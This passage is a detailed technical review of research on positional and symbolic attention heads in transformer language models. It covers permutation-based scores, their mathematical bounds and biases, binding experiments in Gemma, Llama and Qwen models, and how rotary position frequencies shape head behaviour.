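Most of the attention stayed at the first place, so the positional score is higher than the symbolic score. But 0.52 is a high symbolic score for a swap that moved so little attention. Even if no attention had moved, s would have been 0.32, because the pair (0.6, 0.1) and its reverse are not at right angles.

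The three heads from the "tea milk sugar and" example show how pure and mixed behaviour affect the scores. Each head has a logit of 3 for "milk" in the original prompt and 0 for the other tokens. The table gives each head's p and s for every possible swap of the three earlier tokens.

| Head | tea and milk | milk and sugar | tea and sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours two places back | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00 |
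| Favours "milk" | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.10, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Favours "milk" only two places back | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.74 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The swap of "tea" and "sugar" gives the same result for all three heads, so it should get little weight. The other two swaps separate the heads clearly. The third head satisfies neither definition but scores 0.74 on both, because its attention becomes even after the swap, and an even pair is equally similar to (0.04, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.04).

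### Why no head scores low on both

The third head's result reflects a general limit. Write (a, b) for the pair before a swap and (a′, b′) for the pair after it. Multiplying out the two cosines gives

p² + s² = 1 + [2ab/(a² + b²)] · [2a′b′/(a′² + b′²)]

The numerators of p and s are aa′ + bb′ and ba′ + ab′, and their squares add up to (a² + b²)(a′² + b′²) + 4aba′b′. Dividing by (a² + b²)(a′² + b′²), the common denominator of p² and s², gives p² + s² = 1 + 4aba′b′ / [(a² + b²)(a′² + b′²)]. In the worked swap, the two factors in the denominator are 0.32 and 0.69, and p² + s² is 1.22.

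Neither factor can be negative, so the squares add up to at least 1. In the plane, every swap therefore lies on or outside the quarter circle of radius 1 around the origin, and exactly on it if one of the two places gets no attention before or after the swap.

Averaging can move a head inside the circle, but not below the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Because p and s lie between 0 and 1, each is at least as large as its square, so p + s ≥ p² + s² = 1 for every swap. A weighted average preserves this bound, so the two scores of any head, in any model, add up to at least 1.

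A head whose scores fall between the diagonal and the quarter circle must have behaved inconsistently across swaps. For example, no single swap can give scores of 0.5 and 0.5, because their squares add up to only 0.5. A head with these scores could have acted positionally on half of the swaps by weight and symbolically on the other half. A head with scores of 0.74 and 0.74 could have responded in the same mixed way every time.

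In the upper right corner, both scores equal 1, which can happen only if the two places get equal attention before and after the swap. This is a counterpart, for pairs of attention weights, of the exclusion principle, by which a head close to both behaviours must have nearly equal logits. Scores close to 1 still allow quite unequal attention. For example, if the pair goes from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.15, 0.15), both scores are 0.95, although one place had twice the attention of the other before the swap.

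### The correlation between the scores

Urrutia and colleagues found that the two scores are negatively correlated across the heads of Gemma 2 2B, and took this as strong empirical support for the exclusion principle. But the principle is a theorem, so measurements of heads cannot strengthen or weaken it. Some of the correlation also arises because heads can occupy only half of the plane. If they were spread evenly over that half, the correlation would be −0.5.

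Another baseline is attention that changes at random. Each pair can be drawn as an arrow at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If the angles before and after a swap are independent and all equally likely, p and s have a correlation of about −0.45 over many swaps, and both average 0.81. A positional score of 0.8 on its own is therefore weak evidence of positional behaviour.

A low score is more informative than a high one, because if one score is low, the other must be high. In the follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure once its scores have settled at sufficiently high and low values, and they report counts for tolerances of 0.1 and 0.05. If a tolerance of 0.1 means one score is above 0.9 and the other is below 0.1, a score below 0.1 is enough to guarantee that the other is above 0.9.

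It also requires sharply focused attention. A head that acts exactly positionally has p = 1 on every swap, but its symbolic number is 2r/(1 + r²), where r is the smaller of the two weights divided by the larger. The table shows how this number depends on the focus.

| Attention on the two places | Symbolic number of an exactly positional head |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.20 |
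| 20 to 1 | 0.10 |

The same holds for the positional score of an exactly symbolic head. A head that is positional from the start of training and only becomes more focused would move from the upper right corner towards (1, 0), so its symbolic score would fall even though it had never responded to content.

### Choosing the temperature

Neither paper gives a value for τ, and the scores can depend heavily on it. Suppose a symbolic head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the statement with the answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255. If every statement has six tokens, the block averages are 0.15 for the answer and less than 0.0001 for the others. Among nine selected statements, eight of the 36 swaps involve the answer, and p is almost zero for these. In the other 28, the two swapped statements get equal attention, so p and s are both 1.

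| Temperature τ | Weight on the swaps with the answer | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The head is the same in every row, but it looks mixed at a temperature of 1 and purely symbolic at 0.01. The problem is much smaller if the experiment moves only the statement with the answer. The positional score is then about 0.10 even at a temperature of 1, because the only uninformative permutation is the one that leaves that statement in place.

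A very low temperature may put nearly all the weight on the one swap with the largest difference, so that the score no longer reflects how the head responds to the others. The weights also depend only on the attention before the swap. If two statements start with equal attention and the swap makes it very unequal, the change gets no extra weight even though it is informative.

### Attention outside the statements

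The formulas divide the whole input into blocks, but the prompts for pretrained models contain more than the 256 statements. General instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" precede the list of statements, and the question and the unfinished answer follow it. The comparisons made by swapping statements exclude the attention on this text.

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the two pairs, not their length. If a swap changes the attention from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.06, 0.01), p is 1, although nine tenths of that attention has moved elsewhere. p is the same whether it moved to a third statement, the question or the first token of the prompt.

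This matters in practice because of attention sinks. Kiya and colleagues found a sink at the first token in nearly all heads of Llama-3.2-3B, and Urrutia and colleagues scored the instruction-tuned version of that model. If the heads in that version behave similarly on lists of statements, the scores describe how the heads distribute the attention that doesn't go to the first token.

A strong sink also interferes with the weights of the swaps. Suppose the symbolic head from the last table puts 99 per cent of its attention on the first token and distributes the remaining 1 per cent as before. The differences in attention between statements shrink by a factor of 100, which has the same effect on the weights as raising the temperature τ by a factor of 100. At τ = 0.01, the head's positional score over the 36 swaps would again be 0.75. Dividing the attention on each statement by the total over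 all statements before computing the weights would remove this effect.

### What block averages hide

A block average doesn't show which words in the statement attract the attention. A head that attends to Alice's name and one that attends to her colour would get the same scores if their attention followed her statement equally well. This is harmless if the question is only which statement a head attends to, but it matters more for heads that select the same kind of word in every statement.

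Suppose a head attends from the final "color" equally to every earlier occurrence of that word and to nothing else. Within each statement, this head is as selective as possible, but all the statements have the same average attention. Every swap therefore gives p = s = 1, just as it does for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. High values of both scores indicate even attention across statements, but attention across tokens can still be very uneven. Swapping single tokens would distinguish the two heads.

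The averages can also hide positional behaviour. Suppose each statement has six tokens and a head's logit at position t is 3 cos(60° · t). The logits repeat every six tokens, so one token in each statement gets 68 per cent of that statement's attention. The head acts positionally by definition, but because the pattern completes a full cycle in every statement, the averages are equal and both scores are 1. Any pattern that repeats several times within a block largely disappears in the average, even if its period does not fit the block exactly.

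Swapping statements of different lengths causes another problem, because it shifts everything between them. Urrutia and colleagues move the block boundaries so that each block still covers exactly one statement. If three consecutive statements have 5, 6 and 8 tokens, swapping the first and the third changes the blocks as follows.

| Place in the list | Positions before | Positions after |
|---|---|---|
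| First | 1–5 | 1–8 |
| Second | 6–11 | 9–14 |
| Third | 12–19 | 15–19 |

This works perfectly for a symbolic head, because each statement keeps its tokens, their weights and its length when it moves. But a positional head can score lower merely because one name or colour takes up more tokens than another. Suppose a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on position 13, whatever token is there, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 18 positions. Position 13 is in the third block before the swap and in the second block after it, so the third block loses nearly all its attention, and p and s both come to 0.74. Statements of equal length would avoid this problem, and so does the follow-up, where each item is one token.

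### Attention weights instead of logits

The definitions and the exclusion principle concern logits, while the scores use attention weights. If the logits satisfy one of the definitions exactly, so do the weights, but the weights can satisfy a definition when the logits don't. For example, adding 5 to every logit after a swap would make the logits violate the definition but leave the weights unchanged.

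More importantly, the softmax exaggerates differences. For example, a head might attend to two single-token blocks, with each logit the sum of a token value and a position value. The first token has value 4, the first position has value 7, and the second token and second position both have value 0. Swapping the tokens changes the logits at the two positions from 11 and 0 to 7 and 4.

Replacing the first token with the second lowers the logit at the first position by 4, so token content clearly affects this head. The distances from the previous section are C = 8 from positional behaviour and R = 24.5 from symbolic behaviour, so the head is well short of both. After the softmax, however, the first position receives nearly all of the two blocks' combined attention before the swap and 95 per cent of it afterwards. The swap gives a positional score of p = 1.00 and a symbolic score of s = 0.05,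 as expected for a pure positional head.

The scores therefore indicate whether positional or symbolic influence is stronger on the given input, and a much weaker influence of the other kind can go unnoticed. This may be the right thing to measure, because a head passes on information according to its attention weights. But a head that counts as pure by its scores need not be close to meeting either definition. This could matter on longer prompts or with other tokens, where the weaker influence might become the stronger one.

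### Swapped text instead of swapped vectors

The score formulas, like the definitions, are based on permuting the vectors that enter the head. For pretrained models, Urrutia and colleagues permute the prompt instead, which can give different results beyond the first layer.

Such differences can come from changes in the keys, as with the induction heads in the previous section. They can also come from changes in the query, which the definition holds fixed. Suppose an early head finds Alice's statement and writes its position in the list into the vector of the final "color". A later head reads this position from the query and attends there, regardless of which statement is at that place. By the definition, the later head acts positionally. But if Alice's statement moves from place 10 to place 200, the early head writes 200 into the query, and the later head's attention moves there too. The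 experiment would give the later head a high symbolic score.

The score in this case describes everything the model does up to that head, including finding Alice by name, while the definition covers only the last step, which the head itself performs. Both are reasonable to measure, but a high symbolic score in a deep layer does not establish that the head itself compares content.

The follow-up claims that testing only swaps loses no generality. Because of the same distinction, this is true for the exact definition but not for the scores. When swaps change the text, the first swap in a sequence alters the vectors that the second starts from, and scores that compare every swap with the original prompt do not cover this.

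One could apply the definition more directly. A single run of the model gives the query and all the keys before rotation. Rotating each key to every position then produces the whole logit table, from which one can compute C and R without new prompts. This would keep the query and the context fixed in every layer, and would avoid block averages and the temperature. However, as described earlier, one dominant token hardly affects C and R in a long prompt.

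### Computing cost

In the follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues describe the method as efficient because, unlike some other interpretability methods, it does not require training another model. Using cross-layer transcoders, for example, requires training additional networks to predict a layer's output from the activity of earlier layers. Computing the scores requires only attention weights, and the scores apply to any task whose input can be rearranged.

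The computation still took much longer than training the models, two small transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer. Urrutia and colleagues scored them repeatedly during training.

| Step | Time for both models |
|---|---|
| Training | 55 minutes |
| Generating the attention weights | 10 hours of GPU time |
| Computing the scores from them | 17 hours of CPU time |

The experiments also used about two terabytes of storage. Much of the resource use comes from computing separate attention weights for every swap, on every prompt and at every saved stage of training. A finished model needs only one round of measurements. The experiment on pretrained models used nine questions with nine permutations each, or 81 arrangements per list of statements.

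A measure that does not rerun the model on rearranged text would take less compute. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) sorts the heads of GPT-2 and related models into a positional and a content class using their average attention matrices. Each matrix has one row for each query position and one column for each key position. Thornton tests whether the matrix commutes with a set of permutations, meaning that reordering its rows and columns in the same way leaves it unchanged. For example, if a matrix's entries depend only on the distance between query and key, it commutes with permutations that shift all positions by the same amount.

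Thornton aims to find heads that a fixed convolution (a weighted average with the same weights at every position) can replace, and the average attention pattern may be enough for that. But like the earlier labels based on averages, it often cannot show whether a head attends to a token because of its position or its content.

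## What the scores show in pretrained language models

Urrutia and colleagues use lists of names and colours to test whether a model can connect each of 256 people with the right colour, an ability called binding. The task goes back to Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They proposed that a model assigns each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and stores it in the vectors of both members. In their account, the model answers a question about a name by finding the attribute with the same ID.

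In one experiment, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the internal vectors of two attributes. The model still matched each attribute with its original partner, because it used the ID rather than the position in the text. A head that looks up IDs this way is symbolic by definition, even if the ID records a pair's place in the list.

### Early and late layers

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, Urrutia and colleagues found high positional scores mostly in the early layers and high symbolic scores mostly in the late ones. Their preprint shows this in charts. An online summary of the 2026 conference version, titled *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, gives a median positional score of 0.83 in layers 1 to 13 and 0.56 in layers 14 to 26, with the reverse pattern for symbolic scores.

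The early-layer median is unremarkable on its own, because the baseline in the previous section gives an average of 0.81 for attention that changes at random. The late-layer median is more informative. If a head with a positional score of 0.56 responds the same way to every swap, its symbolic score must be at least 0.83, because the squares of the two scores add to at least 1.

In the same summary, the correlation between the two scores is −0.91, much stronger than the −0.45 for random changes. But heads spread evenly along the quarter circle of radius 1 would have a correlation of −0.92. A head lies on that circle if one of the two swapped statements always gets almost no attention, which is probably common with 256 statements in the list. The correlation may therefore reflect how focused the heads are more than how they respond to content.

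Part of the difference between the layers follows from the prompt. In the first layer, the query at the final "color" comes from that word alone, so it is the same whether the question is about Alice or Bob, and a head there cannot use it to single out Alice's statement. The head can prefer some names or colours to others, but the words "likes the color" have the same keys in every statement. Where the keys are the same, every RoPE head acts positionally, as it does on a prompt that repeats a single word.

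A head can match on the name Alice only after an earlier layer has copied it into the final token's vector. First-layer heads therefore cannot show symbolic behaviour that depends on the question in this task, even if they respond strongly to content in other texts. Testing lists with more varied wording would show how much of the early positional behaviour remains.

### From the first statement to the last

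When the question is about the first statement in the list, Gemma's heads behave mostly symbolically. As the questions move down the list, the symbolic scores fall and the positional scores rise, and by statement 256 the heads behave mostly positionally. The model and the task are the same throughout, so a head's scores on one question are not enough to assign it a fixed type.

A head with a high positional score keeps attending to the same position when the answer moves. For example, if the question is about the last statement and the experimenters move that statement to the front, the head still attends to the end of the list, which now contains someone else's colour. The shift therefore suggests that many heads favour the end of the list, which is closest to the question, regardless of which statement is there.

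Such a preference could reverse the scores without any change in how the head works. Suppose a head chooses among nine statements. It gives a logit of 3 to the statement about the person in the question and 0 to the others, then adds 4 to whichever statement comes last. The experimenters swap the statement being tested with each of the other eight and weight all swaps equally. The table gives the head's scores and its distances from positional behaviour (C) and symbolic behaviour (R), as defined for the exclusion principle.

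| Question about | Positional score | Symbolic score | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Last statement | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

If the question is about the first statement, seven of the eight swaps do not involve the last place, and the attention on the two swapped places moves with the statement. If the question is about the last statement, every swap involves the last place, whose bonus outweighs the match. The head applies the same rule to both questions, and its distances from the two definitions do not change. Some heads might favour the last two or three places, and averaging over them would spread the change over several questions.

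The heads may also behave differently from question to question, because the question affects the query in all but the earliest layers. The published scores do not distinguish this from a fixed preference for the end of the list, but computing a head's logit table for each question would. If the preference is fixed, the columns for late positions would have higher logits in every table. If the head's behavior changes, the pattern of rows and columns would differ between tables.

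### The other four models

Urrutia and colleagues repeated the measurements on two Llama models and two Qwen models, all of them instruction-tuned.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 672 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 336 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 336 |

For questions about the first statement, symbolic behaviour is dominant in all five models. The preprint also plots how the scores of the four additional models change with the location of the answer, but its text describes the reversal only for Gemma.

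In their 2026 follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues write that early heads behave positionally and deeper heads symbolically in "many real models". The evidence comes from five models in three families, the largest with about three billion parameters, all given the same kind of list. The models' agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of Gemma's training, but it could still come from the task, since the final "color" gives a first-layer head no information about the name in any of them.

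### Retrieval by place, by word and by pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding by changing a model's internal vectors and recording how its answers changed. It covered nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two binding tasks, and two of the models were tested on eight more.

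In their method, called an interchange intervention, the researchers run the model on two prompts and copy a vector from the second run into the same place in the first. For example, the first prompt might state that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and ask what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the vector of the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on the information in that vector.

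| Information in the copied vector | What the model retrieves from the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: Ann's statement is second | The item in the second statement | jam |
| Lexical: the name "Ann" | The item in Ann's statement | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | The item in Tim's statement | tea |

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism useful, even though the model must already have identified the word it is about to retrieve. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes later. If the question is who loves tea, the model cannot search the names for one whose vector contains information about "tea". An earlier step has to identify Tim in another way, and a later step can then use a pointer to retrieve his name.

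The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied vector already contained that answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model answered "cod" when they copied the vector from the next layer, after retrieval, but not when they copied it from the usual layer. The vector in the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer to a word that the first prompt didn't contain.

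In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the last token's vector carries the relevant information in layers 16 to 18. With 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to a group at the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour when it pointed to the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms but came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so the model seems to encode position only roughly.

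In the middle of the list, the other mechanisms contribute more. The reflexive mechanism dominates when the answer is the first item in a group, the lexical mechanism dominates when it is the last, and both contribute when it is the item in between. In Urrutia and colleagues' statements, the colour comes after the name, so if the result carries over to their task, models should answer questions about the middle of the list mainly by looking for the name.

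### How much each mechanism contributes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula that predicts how likely the model is to choose each group. For group i, it adds up three terms:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive information. (This R is unrelated to the distance R from symbolic behaviour.) Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on group P, whose width σ depends on P's position in the list. The positional information therefore also supports groups near P, while the other two kinds support only one group each. A softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

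With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each, averaged the resulting probabilities and fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations. The table shows the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Terms in the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
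|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, all on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The second-to-last row represents what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, that models retrieve the answer only by its group's position. It averages 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. But the comparison penalizes predictions that put all the probability on a single group. With the bell curve, position alone averages 0.76, and no other single term exceeds 0.55 for any item. The results are evidence against retrieval by exact position, but approximate position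 is still the most useful of the three kinds of information for predicting this model's answers.

The researchers also inserted up to 500 tokens of filler sentences between each pair of neighboring groups. The pattern hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times longer. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had less influence, while the positional one had more but was less precise. The positional information had almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the list, except the very first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

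### What swaps and interventions can each detect

At the beginning of the list, Urrutia and colleagues find mostly symbolic heads, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues find retrieval by position. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies use "positional" in different senses.

If the experimenters move Tim's statement and ask again what Tim loves, the positional information, the name and the pointer all identify the statement's new position. A head that uses any of the three therefore gets a high symbolic score, like the head in the previous section that reads the position of Alice's statement from the query.

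The formal definition may not separate the mechanisms either. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the items' vectors contain all three kinds of information, including the place of their group, so permuting the vectors would also move the information about place.

An intervention can distinguish these mechanisms because the second prompt makes them lead to different answers. It also tests whether the information affects the model's output, whereas a permutation score describes only where a head attends. Later layers might not use what the head passes on, and one can compute the score even if the model gives the wrong colour.

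*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes attention as mainly about how information is routed, and uses conductance to estimate how much each input token contributes to the prediction through a given layer. By this measure, a token could get much of a head's attention and still contribute little.

The scores locate behaviour in individual heads. The vector that Gur-Arieh and colleagues copy combines the output of all heads and other components up to that layer, so copying it doesn't by itself identify the heads that wrote the information or those that later read it. Researchers can also compute the scores without specifying possible mechanisms in advance. If a head attends to the end of the list regardless of the question, swapping statements reveals this even if the head has no effect on the answer. An intervention judged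 only by its effect on answers would miss it.

Both studies used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, so researchers could combine their methods, for example by disabling the late heads with the highest symbolic scores and repeating the interventions. If the model then answered "ale" less often in a case like the example above, that would be evidence that these heads carry out the lexical mechanism. If nothing changed, the heads' attention to the right statement would matter less than their scores suggest.

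### Other tasks and a measure based on weights

The follow-up by Urrutia and colleagues applies the scores to two other tasks, in small models trained for the purpose. It also tests three commercial models, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only for accuracy. Computing the scores requires attention weights, which the providers of such models don't release. Urrutia and colleagues propose, as future work, tracking the scores as larger language models train.

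*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) takes another approach, which requires no prompt. It splits the matrix that determines a RoPE head's logits into a part that doesn't depend on distance and a part that does:

W_Qᵀ W_K + W_Qᵀ [R(Δ) − I] W_K

W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, R(Δ) is the rotation for a distance of Δ tokens, and I is the identity matrix. ρ measures the size of the second part relative to the first over a range of distances. It is low for content heads and high for positional heads. In four RoPE models, ρ correlates with how strongly heads show induction behaviour.

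If ρ is zero, the logits do not depend on position at any of the sampled distances, so the head acts symbolically on every input within that range. A high ρ means only that the head can respond to position. It could still act symbolically on a particular prompt if the vectors hardly use the part of the matrix that depends on distance. ρ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for a question about the first statement as for one about the last.

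## How rotary frequencies produce the two behaviours

The measure ρ treats all of a head's rotations together. But RoPE rotates different parts of a query and key at different speeds, and each part's speed limits how much it can respond to position.

### One head as a sum of small heads

For queries and keys with d entries, a RoPE logit is the sum of what d/2 pairs contribute, each rotating at its own frequency:

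L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_{d/2}

Each term uses one pair from the query, the matching pair from the key and one frequency, so it is itself the logit of a head with two-dimensional queries and keys. Urrutia and colleagues use this to compute a positional and a symbolic score for every frequency of a head.

In Gemma 2 2B, each query and key has 256 entries, grouped into 128 pairs that each rotate at a different frequency. The fastest pair rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, completing a full turn every 6.3 tokens. Each subsequent pair is about 7 per cent slower than the one before, and the slowest takes about 58,000 tokens to complete a turn.

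A head's score is not the average of its scores for single frequencies. Adding logits multiplies attention weights, so one frequency with large logits can outweigh many with small ones. The logit a frequency contributes can be no larger than the length of the query's coordinate pair at that frequency times the length of the key's.

### Slow and fast rotation

If a query and a key have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation, their logit is the cosine of the product of the frequency and the distance between their token positions.

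| Frequency (radians per token) | Distance 1 | Distance 10 | Distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the slowest of these frequencies, the key has nearly the same logit at all three distances, so any difference between logits must come from the tokens. At one radian per token, moving the same key from distance 1 to distance 10 turns a positive logit into a negative one.

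Adding a second token shows how rotation can override content. Suppose that, before rotation, the key for "milk" points in the same direction as the query and the key for "tea" points 60 degrees ahead of the query.

| Token and frequency | One place back | Two places back | Three places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk, 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tea, 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| milk, 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |
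| tea, 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.37 |

At the slow frequency, "milk" has the higher logit at every distance because its key matches the query better. At the fast frequency, "tea" has the higher logit at all three distances because the rotation aligns its key with the query at a distance of about one token.

The fast pair is neither symbolic, since its rows vary, nor positional, since the two tokens have different logits at the same distance. Positional behaviour requires both a fast rotation and nearly identical keys for every token, which training has to produce. If both keys pointed in the query's direction, both tokens would have logits of 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99, which would depend only on distance.

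Two weight vectors produce the two entries of each pair. According to Urrutia and colleagues' summary, Yiting Chen and Junchi Yan (2024) found that pairs with perpendicular weight vectors respond more to meaning, while the others are more sensitive to position. A possible reason is that when the weight vectors are nearly parallel, the two entries rise and fall together, so the pair stays close to a single line whatever the token is. Perpendicular weight vectors let the pair's direction vary with the token.

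### Frequencies in Gemma 7B

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) first linked frequency to behaviour in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* They mainly studied Gemma 7B, an earlier and larger relative of Gemma 2 2B that also has 128 frequencies per head.

Barbero and colleagues argued that RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens when queries and keys point in the same direction, but not in general. This weakening had been a common explanation for RoPE's success. They proved that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest logit at that distance. If queries and keys are random, the expected logit is zero at every distance.

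They then measured the lengths of the query and key pairs at each frequency, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones. Fast pairs reached notable lengths mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes it.

Two of the 16 heads in the first layer had unusually long fast pairs. One attends from each token to itself and the other to the previous token, apparently regardless of content. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of the fastest frequencies consistently identified such positional heads. They also proved that a head without position encoding cannot produce either pattern, because copies of a repeated token have identical keys and must get equal weights.

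The evidence that slow frequencies carry meaning is less direct, and Barbero and colleagues present the claim as a conjecture. Long pairs can produce large logits, but if all keys share the same long component at a slow frequency, that component raises every logit by nearly the same amount and hardly changes the attention weights.

Barbero and colleagues give an example of another use of slow frequencies. A head in Gemma 7B attends from the "m" in "I'm" to the apostrophe before it. When the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker instead. They think that fast frequencies detect the apostrophe one place back, while a band of slow ones directs attention to the marker. The slow pairs in this head therefore seem to produce an attention sink. This behaviour is formally symbolic, because attention follows the marker at any distance, but it involves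 little comparison of meaning. The apostrophe detector depends on token and distance together, like the head that favours "milk" only two places back.

### Removing the slowest rotations

Even a slow rotation changes the logits if the text is long enough. With the standard setting, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 can process. Llama 3 uses a setting that slows this pair by a factor of about 50. Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which keeps the slowest pairs in the query and key but doesn't rotate them, so their contribution no longer depends on distance. Here p is the share of frequencies that still rotate.

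The models use the two-billion-parameter Gemma design and were trained from scratch on two datasets, Wiki and FlanV2, with up to 8,000 tokens of context. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Rotated pairs | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
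| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All, with slower rotations as in Llama 3 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations did no harm, as one would expect if those pairs mainly match content. It improved the result by about 0.5 per cent on Wiki and by practically nothing on FlanV2. Stopping the fastest quarter instead also gave a slightly better result than ordinary RoPE on Wiki, but a worse one on FlanV2. The advantage of stopping the slow rotations rather than the fast ones is therefore small in this experiment.

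A context of 8,000 tokens is also a mild test. The slowest pair turns by less than one radian over that distance, so it already behaves much like an unrotated pair. Barbero and colleagues expected larger benefits on longer texts but lacked the resources to test this.

### Scores for each frequency

Barbero and colleagues inferred the role of each frequency from vector lengths and attention maps. Urrutia and colleagues instead applied their permutation scores to each frequency separately, using the lists of names and colours. They plotted the results for all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B and for six heads in each of the four Llama and Qwen models. The Llama and Qwen models have 32 or 64 frequencies per head.

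In Gemma, low frequencies have high symbolic scores and moderately high frequencies have high positional scores. At the highest frequencies, some heads score high on both. The same pattern appears across layers, including late ones where the heads as a whole are mostly symbolic.

Part of this pattern follows from how far each frequency rotates over the list. If each statement takes six tokens, the list is about 1,500 tokens long. Over that distance, 51 of Gemma's 128 frequencies make less than one full turn, and 19 make less than a tenth of a turn. The slowest pair turns by less than 10 degrees. Its logits can hardly change with position within the list, so any distinction it makes between statements must depend mostly on content. A symbolic score for the slowest frequencies is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

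The positional scores at moderately high frequencies are more informative. A fast pair can mix the effects of token and distance, as in the example with "tea" and "milk". It acts positionally only if its keys are similar across tokens, which RoPE itself does not ensure.

### Head 12:0

Urrutia and colleagues look more closely at the first head of Gemma's layer 12 (12:0), which has fairly high positional and symbolic scores overall. At a low frequency, its attention moves with the statements when they swap places. At a higher frequency, its attention stays where it was. At one of the highest, its attention is spread evenly both before and after the swap.

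They explain the overall scores by the size of the contribution at each frequency. Most of the total is at the lowest frequencies, which accounts for the high symbolic score. The rest covers a wide range of intermediate frequencies, which would raise the positional score. The head would then mix symbolic and positional parts, and its high scores on both would not require each part to spread its attention evenly.

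The explanation depends on what the sizes measure. The paper's text describes them as lengths of key vectors, but the plot's caption describes them as norms of the logits. A long key contributes little to the logit if the matching part of the query is short. Even large logits have no effect on the attention weights if they are the same for every token, which can easily happen at low frequencies. A better measure would be how much the logits at each frequency vary between statements.

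A separate plot of the head's queries and keys for a list of 64 statements supports the account of the positional frequencies. At the plotted frequency, where the head behaves positionally, the queries and keys resemble those of a small model that Urrutia and colleagues trained to find a token by its position. The keys in that model all point in nearly the same direction, as positional behaviour requires.

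### Whether the fastest frequencies spread attention evenly

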